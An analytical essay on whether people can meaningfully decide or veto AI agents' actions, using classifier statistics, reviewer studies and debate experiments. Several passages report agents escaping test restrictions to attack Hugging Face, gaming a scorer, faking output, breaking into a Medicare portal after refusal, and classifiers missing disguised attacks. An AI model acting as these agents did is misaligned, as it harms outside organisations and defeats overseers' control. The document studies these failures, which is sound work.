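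Officers in the nuclear command post can review the possible threats the AI flags as long as there are only a few a week. The AI's faster ranking helps only if the officers can spend the time it saves on their review.

### Sorting actions by stakes

A good objection to these calculations is that most of an agent's actions, such as opening a file, are trivial or easy to undo and don't need a person's approval. The human-decision rule might still be practical if a person decided only the few actions that matter.

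Anthropic's study of agents in practice supports the premise. It covered nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running a program or sending a message, by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. However, Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated. Humans were also involved in only 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, where their involvement was probably more useful, compared with 87% on the simplest.

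At one action a minute, the company's 30,000 agents would take 1.8 million actions an hour. If 0.8% of those were irreversible, people would have to review 14,400 an hour. That would take 480 reviewers at any moment, compared with 60,000 to review every action. Covering all shifts would still take about 2,000 staff, so the company would have to sort actions more finely, and something would have to look at all 1.8 million to do the sorting.

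Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because a reviewer can undo them from the project's history. Everything else goes to a classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then checks whatever it flagged more carefully. The classifier sees the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

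To sort actions, the sorter has to know what each action will do, whose property it affects, and what the user agreed to. The command may not show what an action will do, since an agent can write a harmful program to a file and then run the file. Ownership can also be unclear. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of a program, and the agent began deleting copies on the shared server when the user may have meant only those on his own machine.

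People can do some of this sorting with a simple rule. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the classifier handle all his own coding but goes back to approving each step when Claude comments on other teams' work. His rule depends on who a mistake would affect, which is often easier to know than how bad it would be.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones that agents had actually attempted. At those rates, in the earlier example of a million actions a day with ten harmful ones, it would flag about 4,000 harmless actions and eight of the ten harmful ones each day. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate might be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Both rates also come from programming, and the classifier might do worse on a fleet that also answers customers.

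| What people review | Reviews a day | Full-time staff | Harmful actions stopped a day, if reviewers catch 90% | If they catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000,000 | 5,800 | 9 | 1.4 |
| A random 1% | 10,000 | 58 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| What the classifier flags | 4,000 | 23 | 7.5 | 1.1 |

Sorting is the best use of 23 people, because it stops about 80 times as many harmful actions as the random sample with fewer than half the reviews. But for every harmful action in the reviewers' queue there are about 480 harmless ones, for the same reason that most missile alarms are false. Queues like this produce approval fatigue, so the last column is probably closer to what would happen than the one before it.

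Companies that build AI coding agents keep most blocked actions away from people. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The user hears about it only if the agent asks, or after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Cursor, a rival coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, while only about 7% of chats lead to any interruption. This may well be safer than asking people about everything, but it means that the classifier makes the decisions and a person reviews only some of the blocks. Most people would not understand a human-decision rule that way.

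Sorting has several problems that a lower error rate would not fix. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (the pull request), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. A person reading the same exchange might make the same mistake.

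Attackers can also disguise what they are doing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and it missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Those attacks were harder to spot than ordinary mistakes, so neither figure measures how often the classifier fails in normal use. But anyone who wants to get something past human reviewers has a reason to target the classifier that decides what those reviewers see.

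Some rules that sort decisions by stakes rely on a review that may never happen. Edits inside a project, for example, count as low-stakes because somebody can check and undo them later. In a study of one firm by He and colleagues, about a third of the changes reached the end of the process without human review.

The hardest failure to fix is that small actions add up. Anthropic acknowledges that its figures describe single actions and not how they combine into longer sequences. Unlike a launch order, a large commitment by the company's fleet can be made up of many small acts. Suppose each of the 30,000 agents orders $100 of extra computing capacity because its task is running slowly. Every order is small and the company could cancel any of them, so no sensible sorting rule would send one to a person. Together the orders come to $3 million, which nobody at the company decided to spend.

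## Who decides in a distributed system

An accountant could at least find the $3 million by adding up the orders. When agents divide a task among themselves, the result may not be a sum of their separate actions, and no single record shows it. That puts in doubt two more enabling conditions, both of which a launch order meets: each decision is distinct, and one person is answerable for it.

### A refund policy that nobody chose

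Suppose a manager at the company with 30,000 agents asks them to shorten the time customers wait for a refund. The company promises refunds for 30 days after purchase. One agent splits the job into four parts and passes them to other agents, which do the following:

1. Make the order number compulsory on the refund form, because claims without one take longest.
2. Hide orders more than 14 days old from the customer's account page, so that the page loads faster.
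3. Close any claim that has been incomplete for three days.
4. Measure the result, and report that the average wait has fallen from five days to one.

Many customers who bought something three weeks ago now can't find the number that the form requires, so the company closes their claims. The company has roughly halved its refund period, but no agent chose to do that and it isn't stated in any of the changes. A reviewer who spent two careful minutes on each change would probably have approved them all, because each is sensible and easy to undo. Hiring more reviewers would not help, because the harm comes from the changes in combination.

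Someone could still have caught the problem by watching how many refunds went to customers in their third and fourth weeks. But the manager had asked about waiting times, and those had improved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

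Nobody ordered the attack. The agents had found a way to produce answers without solving the test problems, and wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject those answers. Many joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked. One agent found a way into Hugging Face that hundreds of others were using within hours. A different agent organised much of the wider cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its scorer never made the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

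Something like an order appeared once. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Missile crews check an order's codes, but this agent did not check whether the sender had any authority. Other agents declined to take part, but their refusal could not stop the rest.

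People at OpenAI did make decisions along the way. The table combines the company's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July failure did not know how much this mattered |
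| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to agents that were using the board to move through the network | Decided that the test need not stop |
| 5 to 8 July | Agents had crashed an internal service | Rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 10 to 13 July | Nothing about the attack on Hugging Face | Let the tests run |
| 19 to 20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led to the agents, and then to Hugging Face | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

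So people decided at least twice not to interrupt a test, but no one asked them whether to attack another company. The staff on call on 27 June had the best opportunity to intervene, because they had a distinct decision to make and evidence that something was wrong. A more cautious person might have stopped the test, but the decision looked minor.

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so nobody there could make a decision about it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected.

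OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this attack. For the most severe alerts, staff are now also expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This gives them a distinct decision and makes stopping the default. If this rule had been in place and the alert of 27 June had counted as that severe, the test would probably have stopped.

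### The Medicare portal

The other case involved one agent and much less harm. On 18 June (early 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. In the Medicare portal, it reached health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence the agent had accessed patient records, and that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

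Someone at OpenAI had set or approved a research task, and nothing about it suggested a break-in. The portal rejected the agent's request, but the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put it. That rejection was the natural moment for a person to decide. If the agent had stopped and reported it, someone could have chosen between asking the agency for the data and doing without.

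It then took weeks for anyone to act on what had happened:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
- Staff there read the email about 36 hours after it arrived.
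- The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

People caused these delays. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and contacted technical counterparts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. An affected government can't decide how to respond to a breach until it knows about it.

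### Who answers for the outcome

When many officials contribute to a policy, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He proposed judging each official by what they contributed, what they knew, and whether they could have acted otherwise, rather than blaming only the person at the top or blaming everyone equally.

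Those questions work fairly well for the people at OpenAI. The team that saw the message board in May knew something, and the staff on call in June could have stopped the test. The questions work badly for the refund example, where the manager made one reasonable request and didn't know about the changes, and machines did the rest.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may act on rules that nobody wrote or can foresee, so it would be unfair to blame either of them. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some harms.

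The usual reply is that whoever chooses to run an unpredictable machine is responsible for that choice. This reply is strong in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards and had seen warning signs, and its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways the company did not intend. OpenAI could have predicted trouble of this kind, though not the attack on Hugging Face in particular.

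Even so, the reply establishes less than the nuclear case does. It makes someone answerable for running the system, whereas a president is answerable for the launch itself. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separate blame for an act from the duty to explain it in public, and the Medicare case shows why that distinction is useful. Kwon flew to Sydney, apologised and answered questions, though he had not chosen the break-in and neither had anyone else. (Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.)

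The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worried about the opposite mistake, blaming somebody who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a machine's failure and protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Much of the blame went to the pilots, and much less to a design that had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

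A 2018 crash in Arizona partly fits her idea. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable and later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Police said the driver had been watching a video on her phone, so she bore some blame. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers.

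A human-decision rule can create moral crumple zones by design, providing someone to blame without providing a safeguard. If a company has a reviewer approve an action every six seconds, the reviewer's name goes on every mistake, and the company can truthfully say that a person approved it. A person can be meaningfully answerable only if they have enough time, evidence and power to refuse.

In the nuclear command post, the launch order is still a distinct decision and the president answers for it, but an officer who passes on the AI's ranking may be blamed for an error he could not have seen. When a combination of actions by the company's fleet causes harm, there is no distinct decision and no one answers for the harm, unless the company makes a named manager answerable for results as well as approvals.

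### Did a government order it?

A government under cyberattack has to judge whether a rival state ordered the attack, and that judgement may determine whether a war starts. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts that Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to make that judgement if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network.

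In the nuclear case, the human-decision rule helps a country judge whether an attack was ordered. Because crews need an order and codes, a real missile launch almost certainly means that someone ordered it. The same inference is weaker for an AI-run cyber operation. Suppose a country suffers one intrusion a year that a rival ordered, and that the rival's agents break in by accident once every 20 years. The chance that a given intrusion was ordered is then 1/(1 + 0.05), or about 95%. If accidents happen four times a year, it falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The numbers are invented, but the judgement depends heavily on how often accidents happen, which nobody has measured.

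More frequent accidents would give the victim a good reason not to retaliate, but they would also make it easier for a government that had ordered the operation to pass it off as a malfunction.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University describes how a crisis could start without any such order. One country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country could interpret the response as an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. He proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, on which a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

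Sisson's rule would help against a system that chooses its own targets during a military operation. It would help less with an event like the July attack, because the people who set those agents to work on test problems did not mean to initiate an attack. The hotline would similarly help only if the government that answers knows what its systems have done. On 17 July OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An honest official in the same position would have denied involvement and been wrong. Militaries may monitor their systems more closely than OpenAI did, but there is little public evidence about that.

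There are also political obstacles. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She expects that nobody in the Chinese system will want to talk until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which "may take days if not longer".

The International Law Commission, a UN body, wrote in its 2001 articles on state responsibility that a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, even when they exceed their instructions. Under that rule, a state whose military lost control of its own AI would probably still be responsible for what the AI did. A state is generally responsible for the conduct of a private company's agents only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct. But a leader with minutes to respond to an attack wants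 to know whether more are coming, and legal responsibility does not settle that.

### How different a launch order is

The contrast with nuclear weapons is easy to exaggerate, because planners, lawyers, warning officers and a general also shape the president's choice about whether to launch. If General Butler was right that the procedure pushes a president towards launching, then the president comes close to being a moral crumple zone too, since he takes responsibility for a choice that others have mostly made.

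People also leave worse records than machines do. No inquiry into a human organisation gets a record of what hundreds of participants were thinking at the time. Historians still disagree about whether the 1995 alarm reached Yeltsin, and nobody has explained publicly how China came to be an automatic target of American retaliation. The investigators of the July attack, by contrast, had about 1,300 agent transcripts with the models' written reasoning, so they could look up why individual agents had joined.

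Logs can contain faked output, and reviewing them is a huge job. Greenblatt reports that agents had deliberately faked output in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes the investigators saw were easy-to-notice tests, and they found no sign that agents had altered the original records. Logs are good evidence only as long as agents cannot rewrite them. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in the week before Kwon gave evidence in Sydney that it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models help review about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents.

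Human and machine decisions therefore differ in traceability only by degree, and the machine decisions are sometimes easier to trace. The more important difference is that every path to a nuclear launch goes through one step where a person with authority says yes or no. A fleet of agents has no such step unless somebody builds one, and in the refund example nobody would have known where to put it.

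Better monitoring brings a person in sooner. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. By October, Kwon said, real-time monitoring had let the company alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. But the agent had still acted before anyone could decide whether it should.

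## Whether a person can veto what they cannot evaluate

If the agent at the Medicare portal had stopped and asked someone at OpenAI whether to continue, that person could have protected Medicare only by recognising that the next step amounted to a break-in. A veto therefore depends on the person understanding the question. AI makes this harder, because people increasingly give AI work they could not do themselves.

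A veto, the power to stop an action that a machine has recommended or is about to take, can do harm, though it may look harmless even in the hands of someone who understands little. A person who stops bad actions will also stop some good ones, so the veto is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

### When a veto helps

Five quantities settle the question:

- p is the chance that the machine's recommendation is wrong.
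- d is the chance that the person vetoes a wrong recommendation.
- f is the chance that the person vetoes a right one.
- L is the loss from acting on a wrong recommendation.
- G is the loss from blocking a right one.

The veto helps when

p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × G

The left side is the average loss the person prevents per recommendation, and the right side is the average loss the person causes.

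Suppose a machine's recommendations are wrong 1% of the time, acting on a wrong one causes a loss of 100, and blocking a right one causes a loss of 1. A reviewer who vetoes 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones is a very good safeguard, preventing an average loss of 0.6 per recommendation (0.01 × 0.6 × 100) and causing one of about 0.05 (0.99 × 0.05 × 1). A reviewer who vetoes 5% of both prevents 0.05 and causes 0.0495, for almost no net benefit. Rejecting one recommendation in twenty at random would give the same result.

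When d equals f, the net benefit of the veto is d × (p × L − (1 − p) × G). The bracketed term is what the company would gain by refusing every recommendation. If it is positive, a random veto helps, but refusing everything would help more, so the company shouldn't be running the machine. If it is negative, every extra veto makes things worse. So a reviewer who can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones is never the best safeguard available.

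Rearranging the formula shows that d ÷ f, which measures how much better than random the reviewer is, must exceed (1 − p) × G ÷ (p × L).

| Situation | p | L ÷ G | d ÷ f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| The same, with a machine that errs a tenth as often | 0.1% | 100 | 10 |
| The same, with a smaller possible loss | 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Launch after one missile alarm in calm times | 99.9% | 1 | 0.001 |
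| Launch after two sensors agree in a crisis | 10% | 1 | 9 |

The missile figures are based on the chances of a false alarm from the earlier Bayes' theorem example and on the assumption that launching on a false alarm is no worse than failing to launch in a real attack. That assumption favors launching.

Human judgement did so well in nuclear warning partly because almost every alarm was false. An officer who dismissed all of them without looking would nearly always have been right. The officers of 1979 and 1980 did look, and had good evidence, but they could have dismissed the alarms on much weaker evidence and still probably been right. A company's AI, by contrast, is right nearly every time, so anyone who overrules it needs information it lacks.

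Anthropic's figures for its programming agent allow an estimate of d and f for real reviewers. Its paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, while ordinary users refuse about 3% of all requests, most of which are presumably harmless. That would make d about four and a half times f. Once the testers had answered 50 requests, they refused only about 5% of dangerous commands, which would make d less than twice f. These estimates are loose because they compare different groups of people. A ratio of four or five would justify a veto over the machine in the first row of the table but not over the more accurate one in the second.

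The formula leaves out the reviewer's pay. It also leaves out the value of having someone accountable, which could justify a veto that would not otherwise be worthwhile.

### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

People who review a machine's advice may tend to accept it with too little checking (automation bias), which lowers d, or to reject it when it deserves trust (algorithm aversion), which raises f.

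Crews have probably killed people both by relying on automated systems that were wrong and by overriding ones that were right. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people, partly because their crews relied on a faulty automated identification. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

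Most experiments on automation bias used small American samples, but Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used a short guide to an aircraft's features to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten timed rounds with parts of the picture hidden. After each answer, an adviser usually gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether it was right.

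People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The chance of switching to an AI's answer was 19% among those least familiar with AI, 29% among people who knew AI a little better, and 22% among the most familiar. People also switched about 3.5 percentage points more often on the harder pictures, which they were least able to check. These rates cover both good and bad advice, so they show how much people deferred to the AI but not how often they were wrong to.

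In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where participants could find the right answer by checking the picture, and only cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The cadets wrongly switched to the AI's answer in 3.9% of these cases and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases.

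Those percentages are shares of all the disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The cadets therefore vetoed about 92% of the wrong advice, but the published counts suggest that both groups also rejected most of the correct advice, probably more than 80% of it. They mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI told them. Someone who does that has a high d and a high f, so the ratio between them stays close to 1.

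The cadets' one real advantage was that they took account of whether the adviser had been tested, which the public hardly did. They switched almost twice as often when they learned that it had been through extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and her colleagues conclude that military education can reduce automation bias. That is plausible, but the cadets had volunteered, took the test three years after the public did, and were better at the task, with 77% right during practice against 52%. Everyone in these experiments also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation, whereas a reviewer who sees the recommendation first has no earlier opinion to stick to.

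### When the machine is better at the task

When a person is worse at a task than an AI, giving the person the last word usually produces worse results than the AI would alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results are quite relevant to vetoes.

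The differences here are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary, so that results on different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone.

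One experiment in the collection used the same design for different tasks, with an equally accurate AI, and got opposite results:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person deciding with the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for deciding whether to overrule it.

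Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's newer review, in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. As of 26 October, it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The pattern has therefore held as AI has become much better, although only 171 comparisons measured the AI alone. AI agents carried out the review, and its human audits were small.

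These studies count every mistake equally, which is a reason not to read too much into them. If approving a fake review were 100 times as harmful as deleting a real one, 69% accuracy might be better than 73%, depending on which mistakes the people removed. The averages do not include d and f, which are what matter for a safeguard.

Some studies come close to measuring d. The evidence survey *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that radiologists who read mammograms correctly about 80% of the time got only 20% to 45% right when given a wrong suggestion supposedly from an AI. Experience reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. The survey also describes an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

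The recruiters' behaviour is a problem for anyone relying on a veto. When the machine improves, p falls, and the formula then requires a more discerning reviewer. But reviewers check a better machine less, so d falls too. In the first example, if p dropped from 1% to 0.1% and d from 60% to 20%, the veto would prevent a loss of 0.02 per recommendation and cause one of 0.05. The company would do better without the veto, but it would have less protection if the machine started to fail.

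Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that AI in nuclear early warning may not give leaders the extra time that some hope for. High accuracy in tests cannot rule out a rare false alarm, and a false alarm could start a war, so somebody has to check each report. The checking may use up all the time the AI saved.

They also explain why a hurried reviewer is likely to agree with the machine. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman found that people tend to build the best story they can from the information in front of them and ignore what is missing. The reviewer can see the machine's answer on the screen, but usually not the case against it. However, researchers who deliberately try to fool AI systems have found errors that no person would make, and a reviewer can catch those if they can see the original image.

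### An explanation from the same system

Asking the AI to explain its recommendation helps a reviewer only if the AI would explain a wrong recommendation less convincingly than a right one. If it would argue equally well for both, the explanation doesn't change the odds that the recommendation is right. Like a second warning sensor that feeds the same faulty computer as the first, it isn't an independent check.

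There is evidence that a model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. A reviewer reading the other explanations would have seen a sensible argument that had little to do with why the model chose its answer.

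Questioning the AI doesn't solve this either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models that learned from human ratings may treat a challenge as a sign that they were wrong and give way even when they were right. If an officer asks "are you sure?" and the AI changes its ranking, the officer has mostly learned that the AI reacts to the question. Consulting a second AI is better, but only to the extent that it fails in different ways from the first. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cautions that an AI rater may share weaknesses with the AI judges it is checking, so its agreement with a human rater does not show that it is independent of those judges.

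Results conflict on whether explanations help people working with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations made no significant difference. In 2026 they found larger gains over people working alone when the AI explained itself, though they call this result exploratory. Even if it holds, explanations could be helping simply by persuading people to accept advice that is usually right, which would improve the average without improving d.

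### What happens when the AI argues well

An AI can also be more persuasive than anyone the reviewer has met. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with someone who tried to change their mind.

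| Who did the persuading | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had researched the topics in advance. In the last experiment, an AI or a professional fundraiser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

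How the AI won matters more for a reviewer than how much it won by. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied to them. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

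Participants were discussing politics with nothing at stake, and the AI had been instructed to persuade them, whereas a reviewer checking a payment has records to consult. A system that might manipulate its reviewer for its own purposes is also a different problem from one that gives bad advice in good faith, but people's inability to notice false claims would hurt a reviewer in either case. The persuasive effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, which doesn't help much when the reviewer has to decide the same afternoon. Limiting the length and speed of the AI's case removed its advantage, and this finding is more useful because a company could impose those limits right away.

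### Checking can be easier than producing

A person doesn't always have to be as capable as the machine to check its answer. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 does. For questions like this, a weak checker can have a d of nearly 100% and an f of nearly zero against a very strong producer.

Mathematical proofs are the best case for a person judging work they cannot follow. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand, which made some mathematicians uneasy. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner wrote out the proof in a form that could be verified from start to finish by a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A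 reader no longer has to follow the argument, only to trust a small checking program and confirm that the theorem is the intended one.

A person still has to do that last task, and it is the weakest part of the method. A proof assistant can't detect that someone proved the wrong theorem, just as a software test can't detect that the company asked for the wrong feature. Each change in the refund example would have passed a test for what it was meant to do. Many decisions made by a company or a president also have no agreed definition of a right answer.

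Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not check unaided. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks the winner. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that an honest debater would win even when the judge could not have found the answer alone.

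Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this on 507 people. The questions concerned ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight, and the researchers tried to make about half the judges start with the wrong general belief. Some judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. For comparison, others questioned a single AI adviser, which was equally likely to argue for the true or the false statement.

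| Who judged, and how | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after talking to one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people voting, weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

People learned something when two advocates argued opposing sides, but nothing when they heard only one. This supports the suspicion that a system's argument for its own recommendation is weak evidence. Results for the weaker AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

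Still, the people who had read a debate were wrong 42% of the time. If they were equally good at recognising true and false statements, d would be 57.6% and f 42.4%, a ratio of 1.4. Group voting raises the ratio to 1.9. That would justify a veto where the machine is often wrong or a mistake does far more harm than a delay, but not where the machine is right 999 times in 1,000 and its mistakes do 100 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked action. Carro and her colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

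*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports experiments on programming problems and logic puzzles with known correct answers. One AI proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged. In three of the five pairs of models, the critic made the judge accept fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many right ones. In the formula, d rose and f stayed about the same, which is what a safeguard needs. One of the judges that benefited, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself, while the model it was judging solved five in eight.

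The critic made no difference in the other two pairs because it was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and because the judge stopped checking the answer and treated the critic's objection as one more opinion to summarise. Elasky and colleagues suggest that anyone planning to rely on the method first test whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge checks what the critic tells it. They found that a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing. All their judges were AIs, and five pairs is a small sample.

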